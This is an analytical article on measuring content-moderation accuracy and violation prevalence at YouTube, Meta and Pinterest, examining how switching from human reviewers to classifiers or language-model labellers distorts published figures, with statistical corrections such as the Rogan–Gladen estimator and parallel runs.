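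Without appeals, the number of restored posts is a poor measure of moderation errors. EFF, a digital rights group, found no appeals on Instagram in the second quarter. Restored posts in the child nudity and exploitation category fell from 16,200 to 10, or from 1.6% of removals to 0.002%. Anyone who treated restorations as a count of errors would conclude that Instagram's error rate in this category had fallen by a factor of almost 800.

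Hate speech appeals on Facebook fell from 1.2 million to 29,900, while posts that the company restored without an appeal rose from 59,100 to 145,800, according to ADL's *Facebook's Transparency Reporting Continues to Obscure the Scope and Impact* (2020). The number of posts restored without an appeal depends on how hard the company looks for its own mistakes, and that effort can change from quarter to quarter.

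Even a perfect appeals system would identify only wrongful removals. Nobody appeals when a platform leaves a violation online, so reinstatements carry no information about sensitivity.

### A new judge or a new threshold

A classifier typically gives each item a score, and the platform acts on everything above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold flags more violations but also more harmless items. In the running example, the classifier flags 1,890 of 100,000 items and human reviewers confirm 722 of them. The table shows what happens without those reviewers. Its last row assumes that a higher threshold reduces the classifier's sensitivity to 60% and its false positive rate to 0.1%.

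| | Items removed | Harmless items removed | Violations left online |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check the classifier's flags | 722 | 2 | 280 |
| Classifier alone, same threshold | 1,890 | 990 | 100 |
| Classifier alone, higher threshold | 699 | 99 | 400 |

Depending on the threshold, the same change of mode can thus multiply removals by 2.6 or slightly reduce them. With the higher threshold, the total barely changes, but the platform removes about fifty times as many harmless items and misses more violations.

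YouTube relied more on classifiers in its most sensitive areas and also chose to tolerate more mistakes there. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Because the classifier was running at an emergency setting, this increase can't be used to predict how it would compare with people at an ordinary one.

### Labels that arrive in blocks of time

Write R(J, q) for the removal rate that an arrangement of judges J would produce on the content of quarter q. Let H be the usual arrangement, with human review, and C the fallback. The change from the first quarter to the second is then

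$$R(C,2) - R(H,1) = \big(R(C,2) - R(H,2)\big) + \big(R(H,2) - R(H,1)\big)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the fallback, including any new threshold, and the second is the change in content. Both contain R(H, 2), the unobserved rate at which the usual arrangement would have removed the content of spring 2020. Survey researchers face the same problem when they don't know how web respondents would have answered by telephone.

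The content changed. Brookings describes record traffic and a flood of misinformation in the same weeks. The rules also changed when YouTube added a policy on Covid-19 misinformation on 20 May.

When people and classifiers both label items every week, an analyst can compare their labels within the same week. Fallback labels come in blocks, so the date nearly determines whether a person or a classifier assigned a label, and adding the date to a statistical model can't separate the effect of the labeler from the effect of the date.

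People assigned the labels throughout for one YouTube measure, the violative view rate, which estimates the share of views that go to videos that break YouTube's rules. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment that Google paid for, describes how a classifier sorts views into five groups, mostly by risk, and people then judge a random sample from each. The classifier affects how many views people check in each group, but people decide which ones count as violations.

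The rate was 0.19% in the first quarter, 0.20% in the second and 0.17% in the third, with margins of error of 0.015 points or less. Removals nearly doubled while viewers' exposure to violations barely changed, which is good evidence against a large surge in the violations that people saw. The rate doesn't show how many violating videos people uploaded, because a video that the software removes before anyone watches it adds no views. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, 42% of the videos removed that spring had no views. Wrongly removed videos don't affect the rate either.

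Even this series may not be representative for the weeks when it was most needed. YouTube acknowledges that it lacked the raters to review every sampled video in the last two weeks of March and the first two of April. Reserving raters for a smaller sample would have been enough for a basic check. Barnett's calculations use 4,000 views a day, in line with YouTube's practice. With 400 views a day, the quarterly margin of error would grow to about 0.05 percentage points, still small enough to detect a doubling of the rate.

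### Records that would have allowed a correction

In ARTICLE 19's April 2020 letter, *Coronavirus*, 75 organisations asked platforms to preserve the content they removed, along with records of which removals had no human review, whether users tried to appeal and which user reports led to no action.

Human raters could still label a random sample of that spring's stored posts to estimate the missing R(H, 2). The sample would have to include posts that stayed online, and the raters would have to apply the rules of spring 2020 and ignore what scientists learned about the virus afterwards. Running the fallback classifier on posts from before March would show whether it differed from people by the same amount on ordinary content.

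Each label should be stored with who or what made the final decision, the versions of the classifier and the rule, the classifier's score, the threshold, and whether the user could appeal. An analyst can use the scores to work out what the classifier would have removed at its old threshold, and so distinguish the effect of changing the threshold from that of switching from human moderators to classifiers.

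The published reports of 2020 did not separate removals decided by software from those decided by people. ADL asked Facebook for separate counts of actions by AI and by human reviewers. YouTube reported that software had first detected 95% of the videos it removed, but that figure does not measure how many removals software decided. The share was already 88% in the second quarter of 2018, when human review was the norm, according to the figures YouTube first published.

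The EU's public database of moderation decisions now holds part of this record, with separate fields for automated detection and automated decisions, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes. Its accuracy depends on the platforms' reporting. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own reports but declared none in the database.

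Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (*When Transparency Falls Short*, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion database entries from eight platforms around the 2024 European elections. They found no significant change in enforcement, but could not tell whether the platforms had changed nothing or the database's structure had hidden a change. The database also covers only the actions that platforms took, so if moderators had to go home again, it would still contain no sample of the posts that classifiers left online.

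## A change of labeller inside Meta's published prevalence figures

To find the violations a platform leaves online, someone has to sample what users see and label it. Meta does this for Facebook and Instagram and publishes a prevalence figure for many of its rules. Wei and colleagues knew of only two other platforms with public prevalence figures, YouTube and Snap.

Meta's prevalence figures can be compared over time only if the labelling stays the same, and it has not. In four reports between 2024 and early 2026, the company attributed rises in prevalence to changes in how it measured or labelled its samples. In March 2026 it announced that it would use AI to help measure prevalence.

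### Sampling views and sampling removals

Facebook (2019) outlined the method. The company samples content seen on the site and labels it to measure how much should not be there. It counts views, so a post seen by a million people weighs far more than one seen by ten. The sample can include violations that nobody detected, that Meta detected but wrongly left up, or that people saw before Meta removed them. Wei and colleagues found the exact method unclear.

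Meta publishes prevalence as a range, such as 0.10–0.11% of views. If that is a 95% range for sampling error, a simple random sample would need about 1.6 million labelled views to produce it. Meta could label fewer by sampling risky views more heavily, as YouTube does. Either way, labelling by hand is expensive.

Meta measures precision on removals instead. According to its *Precision* (2025), the company samples content it has acted on, labels it again and estimates the share that broke the rules. This is a better measure of wrongful removals than the reinstatement counts of 2020, because it doesn't depend on anyone filing an appeal. The first worldwide results, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), were more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake.

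Meta acknowledges that the people who label these samples sometimes make mistakes, so it "may" have two people review a sample and a third break the tie if they disagree. Meta describes this practice for measuring precision, and may handle prevalence samples differently.

The number of reviewers per item can greatly change measured prevalence. In the running example, human reviewers have a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. If true prevalence is 0.1%, using a single reviewer gives a measured prevalence of 0.28%, mostly from false positives. Adding a second reviewer and a tiebreaker raises sensitivity to about 90% and lowers the false positive rate to about 0.001%, if all three make mistakes independently. Measured prevalence then falls to 0.09%, a drop of two-thirds with no change in what users see. Real reviewers often make mistakes on the same items, so the actual effect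 would be smaller.

### Rises that Meta attributed to labelling

In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), Meta announced one rise in prevalence, for violent and graphic content on Facebook. Meta had trained its labellers to recognise violations more accurately, and it wrote that the increase "does not indicate that the platform has more violating content".

Meta gave similar explanations in 2025. According to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), adult nudity on Instagram "appeared to increase" that quarter because measurement had improved, but actual views of it did not increase. In the third quarter, nudity and violent content rose on both platforms, and bullying and harassment rose on Facebook. Meta attributed these rises largely to changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affect how reviewers label the samples.

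The clearest case came in late 2025. Instagram's figure for adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) again attributes the change to training and workflow. The two ranges don't overlap, but they cover only sampling error, not changes in labelling. A reader who took them as the full uncertainty would conclude that people were seeing about 50% more nudity than before.

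Meta's explanation is plausible, since better-trained reviewers should find violations they used to miss. But if it is right, the earlier figures were too low and need to be revised before they can be used in a long-term trend. It's also hard to know whether labelling accounts for all of a rise unless the same views are labelled both the old way and the new way, and Meta gave no such comparison in these reports.

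The same kind of change can also inflate the precision figure. Labellers who are more likely to recognise a violation find more of them in the sample of views, which raises measured prevalence, and they also confirm more of the removals. Suppose, for illustration, that 92% of removals are correct and that labellers wrongly confirm 20% of the incorrect ones. If they recognise 94% of the true violations, measured precision is 88%. If training raises that 94% to 98%, measured precision rises to 92%, even though the moderators have not improved. Instagram's published precision rose from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to around 92% by mid-2026, and a change in labelling could explain some of that rise.

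### The figures for the first half of 2026

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was using AI to "help us better measure the prevalence of violating content", and that its next reports would reflect this. "Help" could mean that AI only chooses which views to sample, in which case the result needn't change, provided Meta weights the sample correctly. It could also mean that AI suggests labels to reviewers or assigns them itself, either of which would change how the content is judged.

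The next figures covered January to June 2026. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credited large language models, which it had deployed "to close enforcement gaps". It did not disclose with these results who or what had labelled the samples, so readers can't tell whether the AI measurement had begun, which rules it covered or how many of the labels it supplied.

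That omission matters because the fall is only 0.03 percentage points, or three views in every 10,000. Either better enforcement or a labeller that wrongly flagged three fewer harmless views per 10,000 could easily have produced it. Both changes may have happened in the same half-year, and the published figures can't separate their effects.

Meta described prevalence in most other areas as consistent. This is weak evidence against a wholesale change of labeller, which would probably have changed more of the figures. Meta may still have introduced AI for only a few rules, or tuned it to match the human raters' figures.

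The other exception was violent and graphic content, which rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta attributed this to real-world events. A new labeller that wrongly flagged five more views in every 10,000 on each platform would also produce this equal rise. Meta has now explained five changes in the Facebook figure alone in two years.

| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation |
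|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2024 | Rose | Better training of labellers |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Rose | Changes made to reduce wrongful removals |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Rose | Largely reviewer training and workflow |
| Late 2025 | 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| First half of 2026 | 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Each explanation may be true, but nobody outside Meta can check any of them, because the published series doesn't separate changes in content from changes in labelling. Across the reports discussed here, Meta attributed several rises to labelling and both falls to its own technology. Better training does tend to raise the figures, which makes this pattern less suspicious, but a cheaper or more lenient labeller would lower them.

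If the same model both enforces the rules and labels the sample, the statistics leave out the violations it misses, which is worse than a one-off jump. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 views would be of violations, and the model recognises 60 of these and blocks them before anyone sees them. Human labellers with a sensitivity of 80% would find 32 of the remaining 40. The model would find none, because it has already judged all 40 harmless, so measured prevalence would be zero while true prevalence was 0.04%. Two different models trained on the same decisions could produce nearly the same result. Meta has not disclosed enough to show whether its own system carries this risk.

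### Meta's tests and its employees' account

The change in measurement came alongside a much larger change in enforcement. In March 2026, Meta planned to cut back on the outside firms that supply its moderators and rely on tools built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June these models had replaced people for about half of review requests, and Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace (2026) cites the Financial Times for both figures in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*.

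Meta justifies the change by citing tests in which the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys a model only once it consistently beats existing methods.

Employees gave the Guardian a different account in November 2026. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they called the result "a mess". They said that "skeleton teams" were left to run moderation and that models take down harmless posts because they miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Users also find it harder to get mistakes fixed. Meta replied that people can appeal, and rejected any suggestion of political bias.

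The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The rise is steep, but the counts include only cases the group knew about, and they don't show how many takedowns were wrong or which ones a language model decided. In October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of the protest coalition No Kings for about 90 minutes during a day of action. Wallace reports that Meta eventually blamed security systems that had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. If so, the error was automated, but it didn't come from a model misjudging what a post said.

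Both accounts could be accurate, because Meta's figures are averages. In a hypothetical case, 90% of items are in English and 10% are in other languages, and people get 5% wrong in both groups. A model that gets 3.9% wrong in English and 8.4% wrong in the other languages makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, but staff who handle complaints in those other languages would still see errors rise by two-thirds. Meta states that its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure how accurate the systems are in each language.

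Showing that a model labels more accurately than people requires a third set of labels that is more accurate than either. If ordinary reviewers' labels served as the truth, the model could at best tie with them. Experienced reviewers are a sensible choice for producing the third set, provided they work blind, as in double labelling, and several of them label each item. The random sample also has to be large enough to report results for each language separately.

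The reference labels should also be independent of the model's training. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), again drawing on the Financial Times, reports that the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If the people who decide appeals also set the reference labels, the model is scored as correct when it copies their mistakes, and an ordinary reviewer who avoids those mistakes is scored as wrong.

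Meta's statement on its tests includes neither the reference labels nor the starting rates, so "10% more violations" could mean that sensitivity rose from 50% to 55%, or from 90% to 99%. According to heise, critics inside the company think its performance metrics are inadequate, which Meta denies. Soon after the March announcement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, urged the company to publish its test results and offered to assess the systems independently (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

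Before the fall in nudity on Facebook, wrongly flagged views can't have exceeded about 0.11% of all views, because the measured rate includes them. If "mistakes" in the test results means wrongly flagged items, 13% fewer of them would lower the measured rate by at most 0.014 points, and finding 10% more violations would push it up again. A switch from human labellers to a model with exactly these advantages could therefore explain at most about half of the 0.03-point fall. However, the test figures are averages and may not hold for nudity. On adult sexual solicitation, a related rule, Meta reports over 60% fewer mistakes than people made and more than twice as much violating content caught.

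### Joining a series across a change of labeller

Statistical offices face this problem whenever they redesign a survey. They usually estimate the size of the break by running the old and new surveys in parallel, then either revise the older figures or mark the break in the published series.

Meta has endorsed this standard. In *Getting better at measurement* (2022), it acknowledged that changing methods changes the metrics, compared its correction procedure to those of large statistical agencies, and promised to adjust past figures "when feasible". It has sometimes done so. Its log, *Corrections and adjustments* (2024), records that it raised a 2020 figure for violent content on Facebook from 0.05–0.06% to about 0.07%. When Meta redefined its "proactive rate", the share of violating content it finds before users report it, it published results for late 2022 under both definitions. But the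 log's latest entry is from August 2024, so it contains nothing on the labelling changes of 2025 or on AI measurement.

A parallel run for a new labeller is simple in principle. For one quarter, people and the AI independently label the same *n* views. Let *b* be the number that only the AI flags and *c* the number that only people flag. The break and its standard error are then

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat{\Delta}) \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

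The approximation works well when violations are rare. Views on which both labellers agree add nothing to the error.

The numbers in this example are invented. People label a million of a platform's views each quarter, and in the third quarter the AI labels the same views. People flag 1,050 views and the AI flags 750, including 600 that both flag. The AI alone therefore flags 150 (*b*) and people alone flag 450 (*c*), so the break is −0.030 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.0024. From the fourth quarter on, only the AI labels views.

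| Quarter | Labelled by people | Labelled by AI | Older figures moved to the AI's basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.110% | | 0.080% |
| 2 | 0.108% | | 0.078% |
| 3 (parallel run) | 0.105% | 0.075% | |
| 4 | | 0.070% | |

If a platform published the human figure for the third quarter and the AI's figure for the fourth, it would report that prevalence had fallen by a third, from 0.105% to 0.070%. Using the AI's labels for both quarters, prevalence fell from 0.075% to 0.070%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

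The last column is a back-cast, which recalculates old figures as if the new method had always applied, here by subtracting 0.030 points from each. The back-cast figures are less certain than the originals because the error in the estimated break adds to the sampling error. For the first quarter, the standard error grows from 0.0033 to 0.0041 points. The error in the break is the same for every quarter before the break, so it cancels out when comparing the first quarter with the second, but not when comparing either with the fourth.

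The parallel run also needs to be large. With 100,000 views instead of a million, the 95% range for the break would run from about 0.015 to 0.045 points, too wide to show whether most of an apparent fall was real. A large run need not cost much if it takes place during the last quarter of ordinary human labelling, because people label those views anyway and the only extra expense is the AI's labels.

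The right way to back-cast depends on why the AI and human labels differ. If the AI differs mainly because it wrongly flags fewer harmless views, the gap stays about the same at any prevalence, and subtracting it works. If the AI differs because it misses more violations, the gap grows with prevalence, and the older figure should be multiplied by 0.075/0.105 instead. The two methods nearly agree for the recent quarters in the table, but for an older quarter at 0.200%, subtraction gives 0.170% and multiplication gives 0.143%. Someone has to read the 600 views on which the labellers disagreed to find out which kind of difference dominates.

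Unlike survey offices, platforms can run the new labeller over stored samples from earlier years. This avoids having to calculate an adjustment between the old and new figures, but users may have deleted some of the posts, and a model trained on the old labels may repeat them. Where there is neither a parallel run nor stored samples, the honest course is to mark the break, state what changed and for which rules, and claim no trend across it.

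Each new model needs a new comparison, so the estimate from one parallel run may soon be out of date. heise reports that Meta told staff to move moderation from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta could make a similar switch when measuring prevalence. If people kept labelling a small random part of the sample every quarter, Meta could estimate each break in the figures as it occurred.

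## Pinterest's classifier-labelled prevalence estimate and its human check

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has disclosed far more than Meta about how it measures prevalence. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest describe a system that has run daily for over a year, in which a language model labels the sample and people check part of its work. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) report in a companion paper, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, that this system replaced majority votes by three human reviewers. Pinterest keeps the resulting prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can examine only the method.

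### From a day's views to one figure

Each day's sample comes from all the posts that at least one person viewed. A post's chance of selection is proportional to its weight

$$w = C\,(s_r + \varepsilon)$$

where C is its number of views and s_r is a risk score from the models that enforce Pinterest's rules. The small constant ε gives every post some chance of selection, even if its score is close to zero. Posts too new to have a score can get the day's median. In three typical set-ups, the sample contains 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 posts a day.

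The language model receives each sampled post with the written policy and returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. The system then weights the labels to correct for the uneven sampling. For example, a hypothetical platform with a million views a day samples 10,000 posts.

| | High-risk posts | Low-risk posts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Risk score | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Views of violations | 2,000 | 196 |
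| Posts drawn | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Violations among them | 500 | 1 |
| Views that each drawn post represents | 4 | 196 |

Violations make up 5% of the sample, but the weighted estimate of prevalence is (500 × 4 + 1 × 196) / 1,000,000, or 0.22%, which matches the true value. Sampling by views alone would have found about 22 violations and more than doubled the standard error. At Pinterest, adding the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

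The weights also magnify some labelling mistakes. If the model wrongly flags one more low-risk post in the example, the estimate rises by 0.02 percentage points, almost a tenth of the total. This gets worse when sampling depends more strongly on the risk score. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power in a simulation, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the 95% interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few heavily weighted posts dominated each estimate.

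People label a random part of the daily sample, which shows how often the model is wrong. Pinterest also tests the model on a "golden set" of posts that its policy specialists have labelled.

### Why the risk score never serves as a label

A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the weights depend only on each post's known chance of selection. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a badly outdated score, the interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth.

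If Pinterest used the score as the label, measured prevalence would change whenever Pinterest moved its enforcement threshold. It would also leave out anything enforcement had missed, the same risk raised earlier for Meta. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) calls this "grading our own homework".

The problem can easily return in Xu and colleagues' own method. Pinterest tests changes to the site by showing different versions to different users, and labelling a new sample for every test would cost too much. They therefore group posts by risk score and use the language model's labels to estimate the prevalence in each group once. For each test, they only count the views in each group.

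In one test, Pinterest filtered out posts with high scores. Prevalence fell by 0.70 percentage points according to the language model's labels and by 1.03 points according to the score method. For a second category, the falls were 0.31 and 0.49 points. Xu and colleagues, who altered the figures for confidentiality, consider the two methods closely aligned, but the score method overstated both effects by about half. This is probably because it assumes prevalence within each score range stays fixed, although a filter can change which posts users see in that range. The method is therefore least trustworthy for testing a filter that uses the same score.

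### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The language model's own mistakes remain, and weighting can't remove them. If its sensitivity s and false positive rate f are known, the measurement equation can be solved for the true prevalence π. Subtracting f from both sides of m = sπ + f(1 − π) gives m − f = (s − f)π, and therefore

$$\pi = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for disease screening. In the running example, the classifier's estimate is 1.89%, its sensitivity is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%. The correction gives (1.89 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 1.00%, which is the true prevalence.

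The numerator removes the false positives, and the denominator corrects for the missed violations. The formula fails when s equals f, because the classifier then flags violations and harmless items at the same rate, so its labels carry no information. When s is only slightly larger than f, the division magnifies every error in the inputs.

Mistakes in the reference labels also carry over into the corrected estimate. If true prevalence is 0.1% and the people who check the model miss a fifth of violations but never flag a harmless post, the corrected estimate is 0.08%, the same figure those people would have reported themselves.

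### The cost of correcting a rare-event estimate

If prevalence is 0.1%, sensitivity is 0.90 and the false positive rate is 0.1%, the model's prevalence estimate is about 0.19%, with 0.09% from real violations and almost 0.10% from harmless posts. Even if sensitivity fell to 0.50, the estimate would still be 0.15%. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping sensitivity at or above a minimum.

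With the exact error rates, the correction returns 0.1%. In practice, people have to estimate f by labelling posts, and a sample of 2,000 harmless posts would contain only two false positives on average. The table shows what the correction returns if the sample happens to contain more or fewer, assuming everything else is known exactly.

| False positives found | Chance of this result | Corrected prevalence |
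|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0.21% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 18% | 0.04% |
| 4 or more | 14% | Below zero |

The variance of the corrected figure is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat m) + \hat\pi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat s) + (1-\hat\pi)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)}{(\hat s - \hat f)^2}$$

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the variance of sensitivity is multiplied by one in a million and the variance of the false positive rate, f, by almost 1. The standard error of f is √(0.001 × 0.999 / 2,000), or 0.071 percentage points. Dividing by 0.899 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.15 points, which is larger than the prevalence. Narrowing it to ±0.02 points would take about 119,000 harmless posts.

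People could have done slightly better without the model by labelling 2,000 random views and counting the violations, which would give an interval of ±0.14 points. Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when a corrected model judge beats the same number of human labels. Here, the condition requires a false positive rate below about 0.07%, even with unlimited model labels. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of user votes on chatbot answers, and none met the condition, though one did on an easier benchmark.

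The same problem arises in medicine. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara County, California, for Covid-19 antibodies, and 1.5% tested positive. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the results in *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity*. When the false positive rate was estimated from 371 samples known to be negative, three of which had tested positive, the corrected prevalence was 0.85%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 2.06%. With 3,324 negative samples, the estimate rose to 1.24% and the interval narrowed to between 0.68% and 1.87%. Testing more volunteers could not have narrowed the interval this much, because it would not have improved the estimate of the false positive rate.

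An even smaller check can make the correction almost useless. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects an HIV rate among pregnant women in East Africa from 5.3% to 2.4%. The standard error is as large as 3.7 points, mainly because the false positive rate came from only 32 HIV-negative people. The same problem can occur when correcting the results of language models used as judges. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether films that language models recommended were in a catalogue. With only three human labels of films outside the catalogue, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

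Cai and colleagues suggest retesting everyone who tests positive with a second, independent test. On a platform, experts could check every post the model flags. If they removed all the false positives in the example, measured prevalence would be 0.09%, which is 10% too low instead of 90% too high. In a random sample of 100,000 views, they would read only about 190 posts. As in triage, the count would still omit violations the model missed.

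### Why the human check needs the same sampling design

So far we have treated f as one number, but a model may make more mistakes on popular posts than on obscure ones. In that case, the correction needs the false positive rate per view, because prevalence is measured in views.

Suppose the most popular 10% of harmless posts get half the views, and the model wrongly flags 0.16% of those posts and 0.04% of the rest. Its false positive rate is then 0.10% per view but only 0.052% per post. If people check posts at random without regard to views, they will estimate the lower rate, and the "corrected" prevalence will be 0.15% instead of 0.10%. Checking more posts in the same way would reduce the margin of error but not the bias.

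Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the human check from the daily sample and applying the same weights. The check estimates the error rates that affect the published figure, even if errors vary with a post's views or risk. But because risky posts fill much of the sample, fewer labels go to ordinary ones. In the earlier example, half the sample came from posts with only 2% of the views. If the model made false positives equally often everywhere, checking 2,000 posts from that sample would give an interval of about ±0.21 points instead of ±0.15. The interval would widen less if false positives were concentrated among risky posts. That seems likely at Pinterest, where specialists usually find that wrongly flagged posts are borderline rather than clearly harmless.

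The golden set can't supply this false positive rate. Tian and colleagues chose varied and difficult posts for it, and its adult-content version has similar numbers of violations and non-violations. They extend the set by having a model pick posts unlike those already included. This makes the set good for finding weaknesses in a prompt, but a model that wrongly flags a large share of these hard posts may wrongly flag almost no ordinary ones.

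A correction that is accurate for the whole sample can be wrong for parts of it. Pinterest uses the same daily sample to compare countries, sections of the site, and newer and older posts. Suppose two countries both have a prevalence of 0.1%, but the false positive rate is 0.05% in one and 0.15% in the other. The measured rates are 0.14% and 0.24%. Correcting both with the average false positive rate of 0.10% gives 0.04% and 0.16%, which increases the apparent difference between the countries from 1.7-fold to 3.5-fold.

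*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure in a comparison of two language models on biology questions. One judge's s − f was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates from only one of them could rank the worse model first with high confidence.

### Model labels against one reviewer and three

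Both Pinterest papers compare labellers with a single trained reviewer who is not a policy specialist. Policy specialists' labels serve as the reference. The table shows the differences in percentage points on two golden sets.

| Labeller | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Adult content (Tian and colleagues)** | | |
| Majority of three reviewers | +4.0 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | +9.0 | +20.0 |
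| GPT-5, prompt tuned against false positives | −10.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced prompt | +22.5 | +47.7 |
| **Unnamed policy (Dobi and colleagues)** | | |
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 |
| Majority of three model labels | −5.0 | −2.7 |

A majority of three reviewers did better than one reviewer on both measures. Every model in the table traded performance on one measure for performance on the other. The newer models' results were much closer to the single reviewer's, but the comparison over time is rough because the two sets cover different policies. Pinterest also uses golden sets to tune its prompts, and a prompt tested on the same posts it was tuned on will tend to look better than it is.

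Dobi and colleagues conclude that the system performs "on par with human review", citing an accuracy within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, within about 0.5%. These numbers match Tian and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1's false positive rate was 20 percentage points above the single reviewer's. GPT-4.1 also flagged 13.8 points more of the golden set than that reviewer did, while the three-reviewer majority flagged only 1.0 point more than the reviewer. A similar F1 score is therefore poor evidence that two labellers will report a similar prevalence.

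Before launching a metric, Pinterest compares the model's prevalence estimate with one based on majority votes of three reviewers, and requires the gap to be within a set tolerance. If Pinterest published those gaps, readers could learn more about the switch from them than from the F1 scores.

Pinterest's figures all show large savings. Tian and colleagues report that automated labels cost less than a thirtieth as much as three-reviewer labels and arrive ten times faster. Dobi and colleagues report that the process costs less than a tenth as much as a human-only one and is about 15 times as fast. The two cost figures would agree if Dobi and colleagues were comparing with single reviews. Pinterest can now measure prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly.

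### When Pinterest corrects its figure

Pinterest's dashboards normally show the uncorrected figure. Dobi and colleagues called the correction optional in the first version of their paper. In the revised version, they added a rule that it should be switched on when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model and people approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect.

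The rule makes sense for common violations. If f is a tenth of the measured rate and sensitivity is 90%, false positives and misses almost cancel, and correcting the estimate would mostly add noise. If sensitivity is 70% instead, the uncorrected figure is 22% too low. The second condition should detect this if people have labelled enough posts to show the gap.

For rare violations, the rule requires a correction just when the correction is least precise. In the 0.1% example, the threshold is a false positive rate of 0.019%, which a single false positive among 2,000 harmless posts is enough to cross. There is a 14% chance of finding none, which would leave the estimate uncorrected even though more than half of the flags are wrong. In the other 86% of cases, the corrected estimate is 0.16% or less, and may be negative.

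However, leaving the figure uncorrected hides this uncertainty. A very large sample might give 0.19% with a narrow interval, even though the human check is consistent with anything from 0 to about 0.25%. A dashboard should show both the uncorrected figure and this wider range. The uncorrected series is still useful for trends as long as the model's error rates stay constant. If Pinterest switches the correction on, it should apply the same estimate of f to past days, because re-estimating f every day would add random error to the trend.

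The metric can also detect changes that are far too small to explain with the human check. In the three typical set-ups, it can detect a weekly change of 5% to 6.5%. At a measured rate of 0.19%, a 6% rise is 0.011 percentage points. The model could produce that rise by wrongly flagging one more of every 9,000 harmless posts. Estimating f that precisely would take about 300,000 harmless posts.

When an alert goes off, Pinterest has the model label the same posts again and sends specialists the flagged posts that most affect the estimate. This uses human time well, because a false rise usually comes from posts the model flagged. But Dobi and colleagues single out unexpected rises as suspect, since labelling errors tend to inflate estimates of rare events. If falls get less scrutiny, a fall caused by the model becoming more lenient could be mistaken for the effect of a successful safety measure.

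### Updates to the labelling model

Suppliers may update their language models, so Dobi and colleagues use fixed versions where possible. On the unnamed policy in the table, sensitivity differed by 18 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They cite this difference as a reason to test every update on a golden set. False positives matter even more when violations are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, losing 18 points of sensitivity lowers the measured rate by 0.018 points, which a 0.02-point rise in the false positive rate would more than offset.

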